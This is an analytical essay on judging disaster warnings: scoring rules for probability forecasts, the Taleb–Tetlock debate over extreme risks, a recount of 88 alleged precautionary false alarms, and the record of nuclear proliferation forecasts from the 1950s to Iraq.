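A yes-or-no record doesn't show whether a warner thought disaster was 2% likely or 90% likely. If warners state their probabilities, critics can use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. Some obvious rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who believes the risk is 1% then expects a penalty of 0.0198 for saying so, but only 0.01 for saying 0%.

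The Brier score, which dates from 1950, uses the square of that distance. The honest answer now has the lower expected penalty, but only slightly (0.0099 against 0.0100). The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

| | Brier: event happens | Brier: no event | Logarithmic: event happens | Logarithmic: no event |
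|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster says 1%** | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| **Forecaster says 5%** | 0.903 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.051 |

A forecaster who said 1% scores slightly better than one who said 5% if the event doesn't happen. The 5% forecaster scores much better if it does, and one such case outweighs about 32 cases without the event under the Brier score and 39 under the logarithmic score.

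The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for very small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster has said 1% and another has said 0.01%. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, almost the same, although one estimate was a hundred times the other. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks for this reason. But under that score, anyone who says 0% before an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

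Proper scoring rules work only if every forecast counts, including those that no disaster followed. In practice, people tend to look at forecasts after something has gone wrong. An earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public. (The scientists won their appeal, but the official's conviction stood.) Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated this kind of judgement in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One forecaster made the best possible use of the evidence, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of that forecaster's predictions. The extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but smaller among the most extreme 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

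*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that warners have a reason to exaggerate if they expect their forecasts to be checked only when the disaster happens. The remedy is to decide in advance which forecasts to score, and then score all of them.

Even then, a good Brier score doesn't mean a forecast is useful. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine a disease that 20% of patients have, which is deadly if missed and easy to cure if caught. One test catches 95% of cases but wrongly flags half of the healthy patients. Another catches only half of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. Doctors should prefer the first test, but its Brier score is much worse (0.41 against 0.14, counting each result as a forecast of 0% or 100%) because most patients are healthy. If doctors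 would treat anyone with more than a 5% chance of the disease, net benefit ranks the tests correctly, at 0.169 for the first and 0.098 for the second.

Some scholars would therefore penalise people more for underestimating the risk of extinction than for overestimating it. Karger and colleagues object that this would distort the forecasts and damage the forecasters' credibility. They want forecasters to give honest probabilities and policymakers to decide afterwards how much worse a miss would be. But a heavier penalty for misses needn't conflict with honest forecasting, because net benefit is itself a proper scoring rule. With a threshold of 1%, a person who believes the risk is 0.5% can expect a lower score if they claim it is 2%.

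### How little a short record proves

Someone who warns of disasters can be right about the risk even if none of them happens. If they correctly give a 1% chance of disaster on each of 100 separate occasions, there is a 37% chance that none occurs.

Now suppose that one person puts the risk of disaster at 1% on each occasion and another puts it at 5%. Each quiet occasion is 1.042 times as probable if the first person is right (0.99 ÷ 0.95). Multiplied together over about 73 quiet occasions in a row, these ratios favour 1% over 5% by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour 5% by a factor of five and cancel about 39 of the quiet occasions. The logarithmic score measures the same evidence, since the two forecasters' scores differ after 73 quiet occasions by 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20.

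Smaller risks take much longer records to test. It takes about 331 occasions without a catastrophe to favour a risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by 20 to 1, and about 3,300 to favour 0.01% over 0.1%. If each occasion is a year, the second test would take longer than any institution is likely to last. The occasions must also be independent, so a hundred articles warning of the same war in the same year count as about one test.

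Even a large record can leave a lot of doubt. Stephenson calculates that the odds of Finley forecasting a tornado were 45 times as high when one was coming as when none was. Because there were only 51 tornadoes, the margin of error runs from about 25 to about 80, which is still enough to show that Finley had skill. Few people who warn about technology have a record with anywhere near 51 events, so a few years without a catastrophe cannot show whether someone who said 1% was right.

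### Does a good score matter for the worst disasters?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead a research programme that won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Contestants gave probabilities for questions such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013, and the organisers used Brier scores to judge the forecasts. The best contestants became known as superforecasters. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called the use of such tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

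Critics of scores for yes-or-no forecasts complain that they test only whether an event passes some threshold, while the harm depends on how far past it the event goes. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who says that the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. This can make sense, because a market with a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10% loses 2.3% on average.

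With disasters the difference can be much larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pandemic will kill more than a million people, and that above that level the death toll follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability of a pandemic at least that large by 10^α. A lower α means that very large pandemics are more common. The average toll of pandemics above the threshold is α ÷ (α − 1) million, which is 1.5 million deaths if α is 3 and 7.7 million if α is 1.15. A forecaster who says "1%" can expect the same Brier score in both cases, although the expected number of deaths is about five times as high in the second.

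Taleb and colleagues estimate that α is below 1 for pandemics, which would make the average death toll infinite. The true average must be finite, because a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, but it depends mainly on a few enormous cases about which there is very little data.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were never meant to measure the worst disasters. The organisers picked questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a "yes", and that would resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from the answers. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. Tetlock and colleagues see the two sides as making different trade-offs between hits and false alarms, which they illustrate with figures loosely based on the tournaments. Better forecasters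 get fewer false alarms for the same number of hits, while Taleb argues for accepting more false alarms to miss fewer catastrophes.

| Share of events caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The bottom row gives Taleb's side some support. For people who insist on catching nearly every event, the superforecasters' advantage almost disappears.

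Tetlock and colleagues also argue that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and separating these from serious claims requires judging how likely they are. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they don't know how much their methods would improve judgements of very rare events.

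In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject the proposed reconciliation. They argue that skill at estimating the probability of crossing a threshold provides no information about the expected loss beyond it. They add that the language of "false positives" suits medicine but not insurance, and that a small error in a probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of the event. They also ask what practical difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

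A change in a probability estimate might make very little difference unless someone's threshold for acting lies between the old estimate and the new one. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a president who raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019. A 10% risk would justify many precautions that a 1% risk would not.

Taleb and colleagues are right that a good score on ordinary political questions doesn't qualify anyone to say how bad a pandemic could get. But "no information" goes too far. In their own formula, the expected loss from events larger than K is

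K × P(loss above K) + the area under P(loss above x) for every x greater than K,

and every term in it is a probability of passing some threshold. So forecasters can describe the danger better by answering questions about several thresholds. In the pandemic example, the chance of more than 10 million deaths is 0.001% if α is 3 and 0.07% if α is 1.15, so a second question would separate the two cases. Checking the answers is the hard part. It would take about 4,300 quiet occasions to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Estimates of the largest disasters therefore have to rest on the history of past ones and on knowledge of how they spread, because the forecaster's own record will be too short.

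### Scoring before the disaster

If the disaster provides too few cases, critics can score forecasts of events that would come before it. Karger and colleagues propose building tournaments around such precursors. A good precursor must be informative about the disaster and have a reasonable chance of happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but it is so improbable that forecasters would learn almost nothing from a question about it. Naval skirmishes that kill a few people in the South China Sea are far more likely but barely change the long-run risk. The best questions lie between these extremes. Critics can already score some precursor forecasts, because people who fear nuclear war have long forecast which states would get the bomb, and people who fear AI have forecast how fast it would improve.

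Conditional forecasts state how much a precursor changes the chance of a disaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a naval battle between two nuclear powers in the next two years. She puts the chance of nuclear war by 2050 at 4% if the battle happens and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall figure has to be 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.6%, so if she has been telling people 10%, her forecasts are inconsistent. After two years, critics can score her 20% and check whether she has moved to 4% or 1%. People who revise a warning only upwards would fail that check if no battle happened. But neither test shows whether the 4% and the 1% are accurate, and the battle is relevant to her forecast of nuclear war only because those two figures differ.

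Karger and colleagues suggest choosing these questions by their "evidence ratio", which is the gap between forecasters' average estimates with and without the precursor, divided by how much the forecasters disagree among themselves. If the averages are 4% and 1%, and the typical spread within each group of estimates is 0.75 percentage points, the ratio is 4. The ratio would be about zero for an irrelevant question, such as whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, so it is useful for discarding such questions. It can't show that the remaining questions matter, because forecasters who all hold the same wrong theory would produce a high ratio.

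Conditional forecasts also suit warnings that people might act on. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease expert, warned that new coronavirus infections in the United States could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody should score this as a prediction, because he was describing what could happen if people failed to act. Stating the condition explicitly makes such a warning clearer and lets critics score it if the condition is met. If people do act, critics can never score the forecast of what would have happened otherwise. Forecasts of how much a policy would reduce a risk always have this problem, because we can observe what happens with the policy or without it, but not both.

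Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that won't resolve for decades, or ever. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can then score a forecast about the year 2050 within days. If the teams can't communicate, and each expects the other to try hard to find the truth, a team's best strategy is to work out and submit the most reasonable answer. In earlier work by Karger and others, forecasters who predicted each other's answers to short-run questions were often as accurate as those who predicted the events themselves.

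Nobody knows whether that result holds for events decades away. Two teams that have read the same books and share a blind spot will predict each other very well, so their shared error won't show up in their scores. Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. They would pair each long-range question that will eventually resolve with a reciprocal one, and trust reciprocal scores only as far as those scores help to predict real outcomes or reduce noise and bias in the forecasts.

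## How many alleged false alarms about technology were really false?

Many warnings about chemicals, foods and machines are now old enough to check. Critics of regulation have published long lists of the ones they consider false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) report a study of 88 of these alleged false alarms, only four of which met their definition of a false alarm.

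### The charge against precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a serious risk before anyone has proved it. Under the version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The version in the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is much stronger because it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

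The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that officials who followed the principle would spend heavily on dangers that barely exist. Wildavsky (1995), in *But is it true?*, went through decades of American scares and judged claims of imminent catastrophe, apart from ozone depletion, "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". Needless rules might even cost lives by making people poorer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income makes a 45-year-old factory worker about as much safer as removing every hazard from his workplace. (That estimate is too high if part of the link arises because healthy men earn more.)

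The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is often listed with these critics, but his complaint is different. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because acting and doing nothing both carry risks, as in the earlier example of fossil fuels. He thinks people overlook this partly because they mind losing what they have more than they mind missing a benefit.

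Counting false alarms can't settle Sunstein's objection, since a regulator could be right about every danger and still do harm by replacing one with another. But his objection is much weaker against the Rio wording, which covers only cost-effective measures. Researchers can, however, check Wildavsky's charge that most of the dangers didn't exist.

### Eighty-eight accusations

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases, including asbestos and overfishing, in which officials had acted too late. Its editors also asked industry for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium bug as candidates for later study.

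Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) set out to fill the gap in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and the agency published an updated account in its second volume. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books, including Wildavsky's. For each case, they looked for a recent review by an international body such as the World Health Organization, then for a national one, and read the journals if they found neither.

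A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as action, but a decision to do more research did not.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
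| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were restrictions on irradiated food, the 1976 American swine flu vaccination programme, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned.

### Acid rain and saccharin

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning fuel, turn into acids in the air. In the 1980s people feared that it would damage forests, lakes and human health. Wildavsky and others replied that acid rain posed little or no threat to any of these in America. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that acid deposition had harmed some very sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. It found no evidence of harm to most other forests,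 but warned that the damage might spread if deposition didn't fall.

Hansen and Tickner therefore class acid rain as a real risk. The evidence refutes the claim that there was nothing to worry about, since mountain spruce was in danger, but anyone who said that America's forests were dying was raising a false alarm. The National Academies say more generally that real cases are rarely so clear-cut. In Britain, meanwhile, a warning about the same danger went unheeded. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, Norway accepted the evidence about sulphur emissions in 1976, but the British authorities didn't acknowledge it until 1985.

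Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label on it. Scientists later found that the mechanism seems to be specific to rats, and most now agree that saccharin doesn't cause bladder cancer in people, so the warning was a false alarm.

The decision to label saccharin was also reasonable. The label described saccharin as a cause of cancer in laboratory animals, which was true, and nobody in 1977 could have known that rats were a special case. Calling the label foolish because of what scientists found later would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome rather than by what was known at the time. The label was also a mild precaution, since people who wanted saccharin could still buy it.

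The restrictions on irradiated food may have done more harm. Irradiation kills bacteria in meat and other foods. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no new uses until the 1980s. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe. By one official estimate, irradiating a tenth of American poultry would have saved up to $50 million a year. This false alarm may therefore have left people exposed to a real danger, the kind of trade-off Sunstein has in mind. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could prevent the same illnesses, but that helps only if food producers improve their hygiene.

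### Recounting the cases

Wildavsky groups unproven dangers with false ones in his phrase "mostly false, unproven, or negligible", while Hansen and Tickner count them as not false in their headline figure. Because 32 of the 88 cases are undecided, this choice matters more than anything else in the count.

The rule that a regulator must have acted also keeps the number low. A commentary published by Cambridge Network criticized this part of the definition. The rule makes sense for studying whether regulators overreact, but not for judging whether warnings are true. Hansen and Tickner accept that large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, yet they leave it out of the four because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. It was still a false alarm, and a harmful one, because many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated.

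The published list allows a recount under other definitions:

| What counts as a false alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's definition | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| The same, leaving out undecided cases | 4 of 56 | 7% |
| Adding all cases where no regulator acted, still leaving out undecided ones | 15 of 56 | 27% |
| The same 15, plus half of the undecided cases | 31 of 88 | 35% |
| Everything not classed as a real risk | 60 of 88 | 68% |

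The third row is probably too high, because one of the 11 unregulated cases is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users. The fourth row assumes that half of the undecided dangers will turn out not to exist. Critics would need the last row to support the claim that most of these alarms were false, but it is hard to defend. It includes nitrites, for instance, which are a real danger because they react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, so in 1978 American regulators sensibly lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the harmful substances.

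All of these figures assume that the 28 "real" risks were real, but Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that many were only uncertain. He objects that Hansen and colleagues treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. He also objects that they counted a company's contamination of its own product as a reason to call a risk real, presumably referring to the benzene in Perrier water. The list of real risks also includes monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration classes as generally safe. If Cox is right about half of the 28, only 14 of the 88 dangers are well established, and most of the list is undecided.

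Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and say they published their reasoning so others could repeat the work. Nobody seems to have reclassified the whole list since. Neither side was neutral. Tickner had co-edited a book on putting the precautionary principle into practice, and the agency that published the review was campaigning for wider use of the principle. Hansen and Tickner point to evidence that some companies recruited experts to deny risks whether or not they were real.

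### What the lists leave out

When the agency published the review, PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs* cited the four cases in 88 and reported that precaution was "nearly always beneficial". This doesn't follow, because the 88 are the precautions that critics had attacked, not a sample of all precautions. The result does weaken the critics' case, since they had every reason to choose their strongest examples. But they mostly chose famous scares, so their books would have left out pointless rules that nobody fought over.

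The agency's own collection has the opposite fault, because its editors chose cases in which something had gone wrong. Doctors knew by 1897 that benzene poisons bone marrow, and the danger of asbestos to the lungs was identified in 1898, but regulators made little progress on either until the 1960s and 1970s. The agency calls such cases "false negatives", but most of them were unheeded warnings rather than failures to warn. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer before 1974 was a true miss, because nobody had suspected it until then.

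The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes this history of disregarded warnings as a kind of "inductive evidence" for precaution. It is good evidence that regulators have sometimes waited far too long. But comparing the agency's cases with the four false alarms doesn't show which error is more common. A researcher would need a list of all the warnings on which regulators acted to calculate the false alarm ratio. If there were 100 such warnings, the ratio would be 4% if critics had found every false one, but 44% if they had overlooked 40 more.

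The past record may also understate how many false alarms a more precautionary policy would raise. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are rare partly because regulators work slowly, courts demand strong evidence, and scientists by convention accept a finding only if chance would rarely produce it. If so, the record reflects a high threshold for warning. Officials who took the precautionary principle more seriously would act on weaker evidence and, like the tornado forecasters of the late 1990s, raise more false alarms. Hrudey and Leiss (2003), in *Risk Management and Precaution*, point out that most controversial environmental hazards are rare, so the false alarm ratio would probably be high. A more precautionary policy could still be better, since each miss may do much more harm than a false alarm, but its supporters can't promise only a handful of false alarms.

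A fairer test would use a list that neither side had compiled to prove its case. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used one in a book described in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. With a generation of hindsight, he judged the warnings in 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected. He found 18 valid and 13 not, a false alarm ratio of 42%. Even if these were a random sample of such controversies, the margin of error would run from about 26% to 59%. All 31 had caused a public stir, so the figure may not hold for warnings that drew less attention. It is still the best available estimate of how often a prominent warning of this kind was false, and it is much higher than 5%.

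Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from officials or campaigners, and more often appeared when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity a warning received did not indicate whether it was true. These patterns come from only 31 cases and have important exceptions. One is Rachel Carson, whose warnings about the pesticide DDT helped create the modern environmental movement. She was writing as a journalist, soon after the scares over thalidomide and contaminated cranberries.

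### From sweeteners to catastrophes

Most of the 88 cases concern chemicals, food and medicines. If one of these proves harmful, some people fall ill, researchers notice, and regulators can withdraw it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky prefer this approach, which they call resilience, to predicting every danger, because prediction requires knowledge that people seldom have. Their argument is reasonable for a sweetener but much weaker for an engineered virus, because resilience depends on people surviving the first disaster in good enough condition to learn from it.

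Catastrophic dangers are also harder to rule out. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people, even though researchers can test substances on animals and follow the health of thousands of users. Nobody can run comparable tests on a technology that might kill millions. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, almost every warning about such a technology would remain undecided for decades, so a researcher would find very few false alarms even if most warnings were wrong.

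Nuclear power is one of the closest matches on the list. Critics argued that exaggerated fear after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 stopped American utilities from building reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner answer that the decline began earlier, mainly because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. These figures are good evidence that fear of accidents was not the main cause of the decline, but they don't show whether the fear was exaggerated.

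Two of the four alleged false alarms, swine flu and the corn blight, were about natural outbreaks, not technology. In both cases officials expected a particular outbreak in a particular season, so everyone could soon see what had happened. Even so, the corn case is debatable, because it looks like a lucky escape from a real danger. The blight did return in 1971, as the government had predicted, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

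## Were the forecasts of rapid nuclear spread false alarms?

Forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons are easier to check than most warnings about technology, because many of them named countries and dates, and a nuclear test is hard to hide. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed six decades of these forecasts, using declassified American intelligence estimates and English-language scholarship. Most were too pessimistic, but several important developments still surprised the forecasters.

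### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by the date given |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could build a bomb within ten years | France had one, and so did China and Israel |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | Eight new nuclear states might emerge within ten years | Two (China and Israel) |
| President Kennedy, 1963 | There could be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s | About seven in 1979 |
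| Leonard Beaton, British scholar, 1966 | 32 potential nuclear states by 1995 | About eight |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive (no date) | Two so far (South Africa and Pakistan) |

These counts include Israel from about 1967, although it has never admitted having the bomb, and India from its first test in 1974. They leave out the Soviet weapons that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited in 1991 and gave up by 1996. In January 2026 there were nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The count comes from figures by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reported in *全球核风险多点升温* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 环球杂志.

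Kennedy's and Beaton's totals were far too high. But they are hard to score, because both men described what could happen without saying how likely it was, and Beaton acknowledged that arms control might prevent it.

McNamara's forecast was better than it looks. India tested a device in 1974, a year after his deadline, and South Africa had a usable weapon by about 1980, so half of his eight countries eventually got the bomb. The other four were Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany. In his memo, McNamara also rated how much the countries wanted a bomb, with China's motivation high and Israel's moderate to high, and these were the two that got one by the deadline. A month later Kennedy gave the public a much larger number without distinguishing countries by motivation, which Yusuf thinks made independent experts more fearful.

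The analysts of 1957 made both kinds of error. Canada and Sweden never built a bomb. China and Israel, which the analysts thought would need major foreign help to make even one weapon in ten years, both succeeded in about that time. (China did get some Soviet help, and Israel got French help.)

Yusuf finds that every country that got the bomb had appeared on some list of suspects beforehand, but the length of the lists makes this less impressive. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, named 12 countries that could build a few bombs within five years and 14 more that lacked only money or technical staff. By Yusuf's count, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009 if every leading suspect had built the bomb. Individual lists also had gaps, such as the CIA's 1975 list of ten candidates, which left out North Korea.

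The dates were often wrong too. In 1963 American analysts expected an Indian test in 1967 or 1968, about six years before India tested. Their estimates for China improved as the test approached. In 1957 they expected a Chinese test after 1967, but by 1960 they expected one between 1962 and 1964. China tested in October 1964.

### Why the forecasts were too high

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one. The National Planning Association, for instance, based its forecasting on measures of industry and technology. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had resisted the temptation. But Canada had no wish to build them, although it had probably been able to since 1957, according to a table that Beaton and John Maddox published in 1962.

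Outside experts were generally gloomier than the intelligence agencies, perhaps partly because the agencies were quicker to ask about intentions. In 1960 the agencies listed Italy, Norway, Switzerland and several other countries as able to build a bomb eventually but uninterested in doing so. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined almost 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the agencies had learned from their early failures.

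That improvement didn't last in every respect. In 1966 American analysts correctly thought that only India was in a position to build a bomb over the next several years. A year after India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten candidates. The test was good evidence about India and some evidence about Pakistan, but very little about Spain, which was also on the list. Yusuf finds the same jump in pessimism after China's test in 1964 and after the exposure in 2003 of a black market run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The agencies also had a poor record of estimating the size of the Soviet arsenal. In 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

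Some forecasters were calmer and turned out to be right. In *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control expert Michael Krepon credits George Quester, who in 1973 thought a new treaty might hold most countries back, and Lewis Dunn, who in 1982 expected slow and limited spread if governments followed sensible policies. But optimistic forecasts could also be wrong. In 1962 Beaton and Maddox wrote that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada could build the bomb but had chosen not to, and they expected this restraint to continue. India and Israel now have nuclear weapons. Beaton made his forecast of 32 just four years later, after the Chinese test.

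### What the forecasters missed

American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953. They repeated this estimate in a report that came out five days before the actual test in August 1949.

In 1963 forecasters expected a Chinese test soon and thought that China would use plutonium. They believed it would not have highly enriched uranium until 1966 at the earliest, and more probably 1968 or 1969. But China's first bomb used uranium. In 1998 India surprised nearly everyone by testing again and declaring itself a nuclear power, although its ability to build a bomb had been public knowledge for 24 years.

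These were serious errors about timing and method, but in each case somebody had already warned that the country might get the bomb. Iraq before 1991 is closer to a true miss. Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that Western intelligence services and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, knew nothing of Iraq's huge secret weapons programme until they found it by accident at the end of the first Gulf War. Scholars had included Iraq in possible chains of nuclear spread as early as 1977, but those chains included so many other countries that they gave inspectors little idea where to look.

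So a low threshold for naming suspects produced long lists but did not prevent surprises. Analysts still needed better evidence about what particular governments were doing.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

The discovery of the Iraqi programme led many observers to think Saddam Hussein had been within months of a bomb. Hymans argues that Iraq was much further away. It had spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium of its own. A crash effort to make one bomb from uranium that France and Russia had supplied also made almost no progress.

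In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because they believed it had rebuilt its weapons programmes. They found no nuclear weapons and no active programme to make them, so the warning was a false alarm.

Hymans thinks the earlier surprise helped cause the later mistake. Throughout the 1990s, officials in Washington suspected that Iraq was hiding something again, and he calls the fear of acting too late next time a key reason for the invasion. If so, the earlier miss may have contributed to the later mistake in two ways, only one of which involves a lower warning threshold.

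The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 may have changed how officials read the evidence from later inspections. Suppose they thought there was a 30% chance that a country had a secret programme before inspectors went in. If inspectors would find such a programme 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower that chance to about 4%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the chance should fall only to 23%. After 1991, officials had good reason to think inspectors could miss a great deal. But inspections had also become much more intrusive, so it was a mistake to judge them entirely by the failures of the 1980s.

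The miss may also have made officials willing to act on a lower probability, which is harder to justify when the action is an invasion. If the war was certain to prevent an Iraqi bomb and did half as much harm as the bomb would have done, the cost-loss rule would set the threshold at 50%, so a 23% chance would not have been enough. Longer inspections would have done much less harm, so a far lower probability could have justified them.

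It is difficult to say how much the threshold fell. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made American leaders more afraid of missing a danger, and officials who felt almost certain that the weapons existed would not have needed a low threshold to act. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) cites diagnoses that blame the failure on overconfidence and a habit of looking for confirming evidence. A record of the probabilities American leaders had in mind before the war would help separate these explanations. Without one, it seems fair to say that the earlier miss contributed to the false alarm, but not that it was the main cause.

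After the invasion of Iraq, many experts were slow to accept that there had been no weapons to find. According to Pelopidas, they suggested that Iraq had moved the weapons to Syria, destroyed them just before the war, or buried them. Any of these was possible, but a warning can't be refuted if the people who gave it explain away every failed search.

In 1981 Israel bombed a half-built Iraqi reactor. Hymans thinks the reactor was no real threat and that the bombing led Saddam to order a secret weapons programme, which Iraqi scientists joined enthusiastically. Others think the attack kept Iraq from getting a bomb before 1991. If Hymans is right, Israel was responding to another false alarm, and its response created the real danger that everyone then missed.

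### Wrong forecasts or averted danger?

Few countries built the bomb, and there are two competing explanations. One is that the forecasts were wrong from the start, because most countries never wanted nuclear weapons or couldn't build them. The other is that the danger was real but governments averted it, partly because the forecasts had frightened them.

Pelopidas thinks the word "proliferation" led people to imagine that the bomb would spread automatically and to overlook the countries that gave up. Experts borrowed the word from biology, where it describes cells that multiply by themselves. By his count, 28 countries considered or pursued nuclear weapons and then stopped, while only ten succeeded. The ten include South Africa, which later dismantled its six bombs.

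Egypt is his main case against the idea of a chain reaction. The country began a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, partly out of rivalry with Israel. By the early 1970s it had lost a war to Israel, knew more about the Israeli bomb programme, and had no reliable promise of protection from the Soviet Union. Egypt still abandoned its programme, although the chain-reaction idea implies that it would have sped up the work.

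Hymans adds that many countries that did want the bomb were bad at making one. He counts 17 serious weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and those took about 17 years. He thinks this is mainly because many of the later projects were in countries where political leaders interfered with the scientists' work. China looks like an exception, but a general who protected his experts ran its project, and it finished three years early, just before the Cultural Revolution would probably have wrecked it.

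The political scientist Nicholas Miller accepts that only India built a nuclear arsenal in response to China's 1964 test, but he argues that the United States largely prevented wider spread because it saw the danger and acted. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes his view that Japan, Taiwan and Australia also began moving towards the bomb, and that American efforts helped to stop them. The United States mainly used promises of protection and, from the 1970s, the threat of sanctions.

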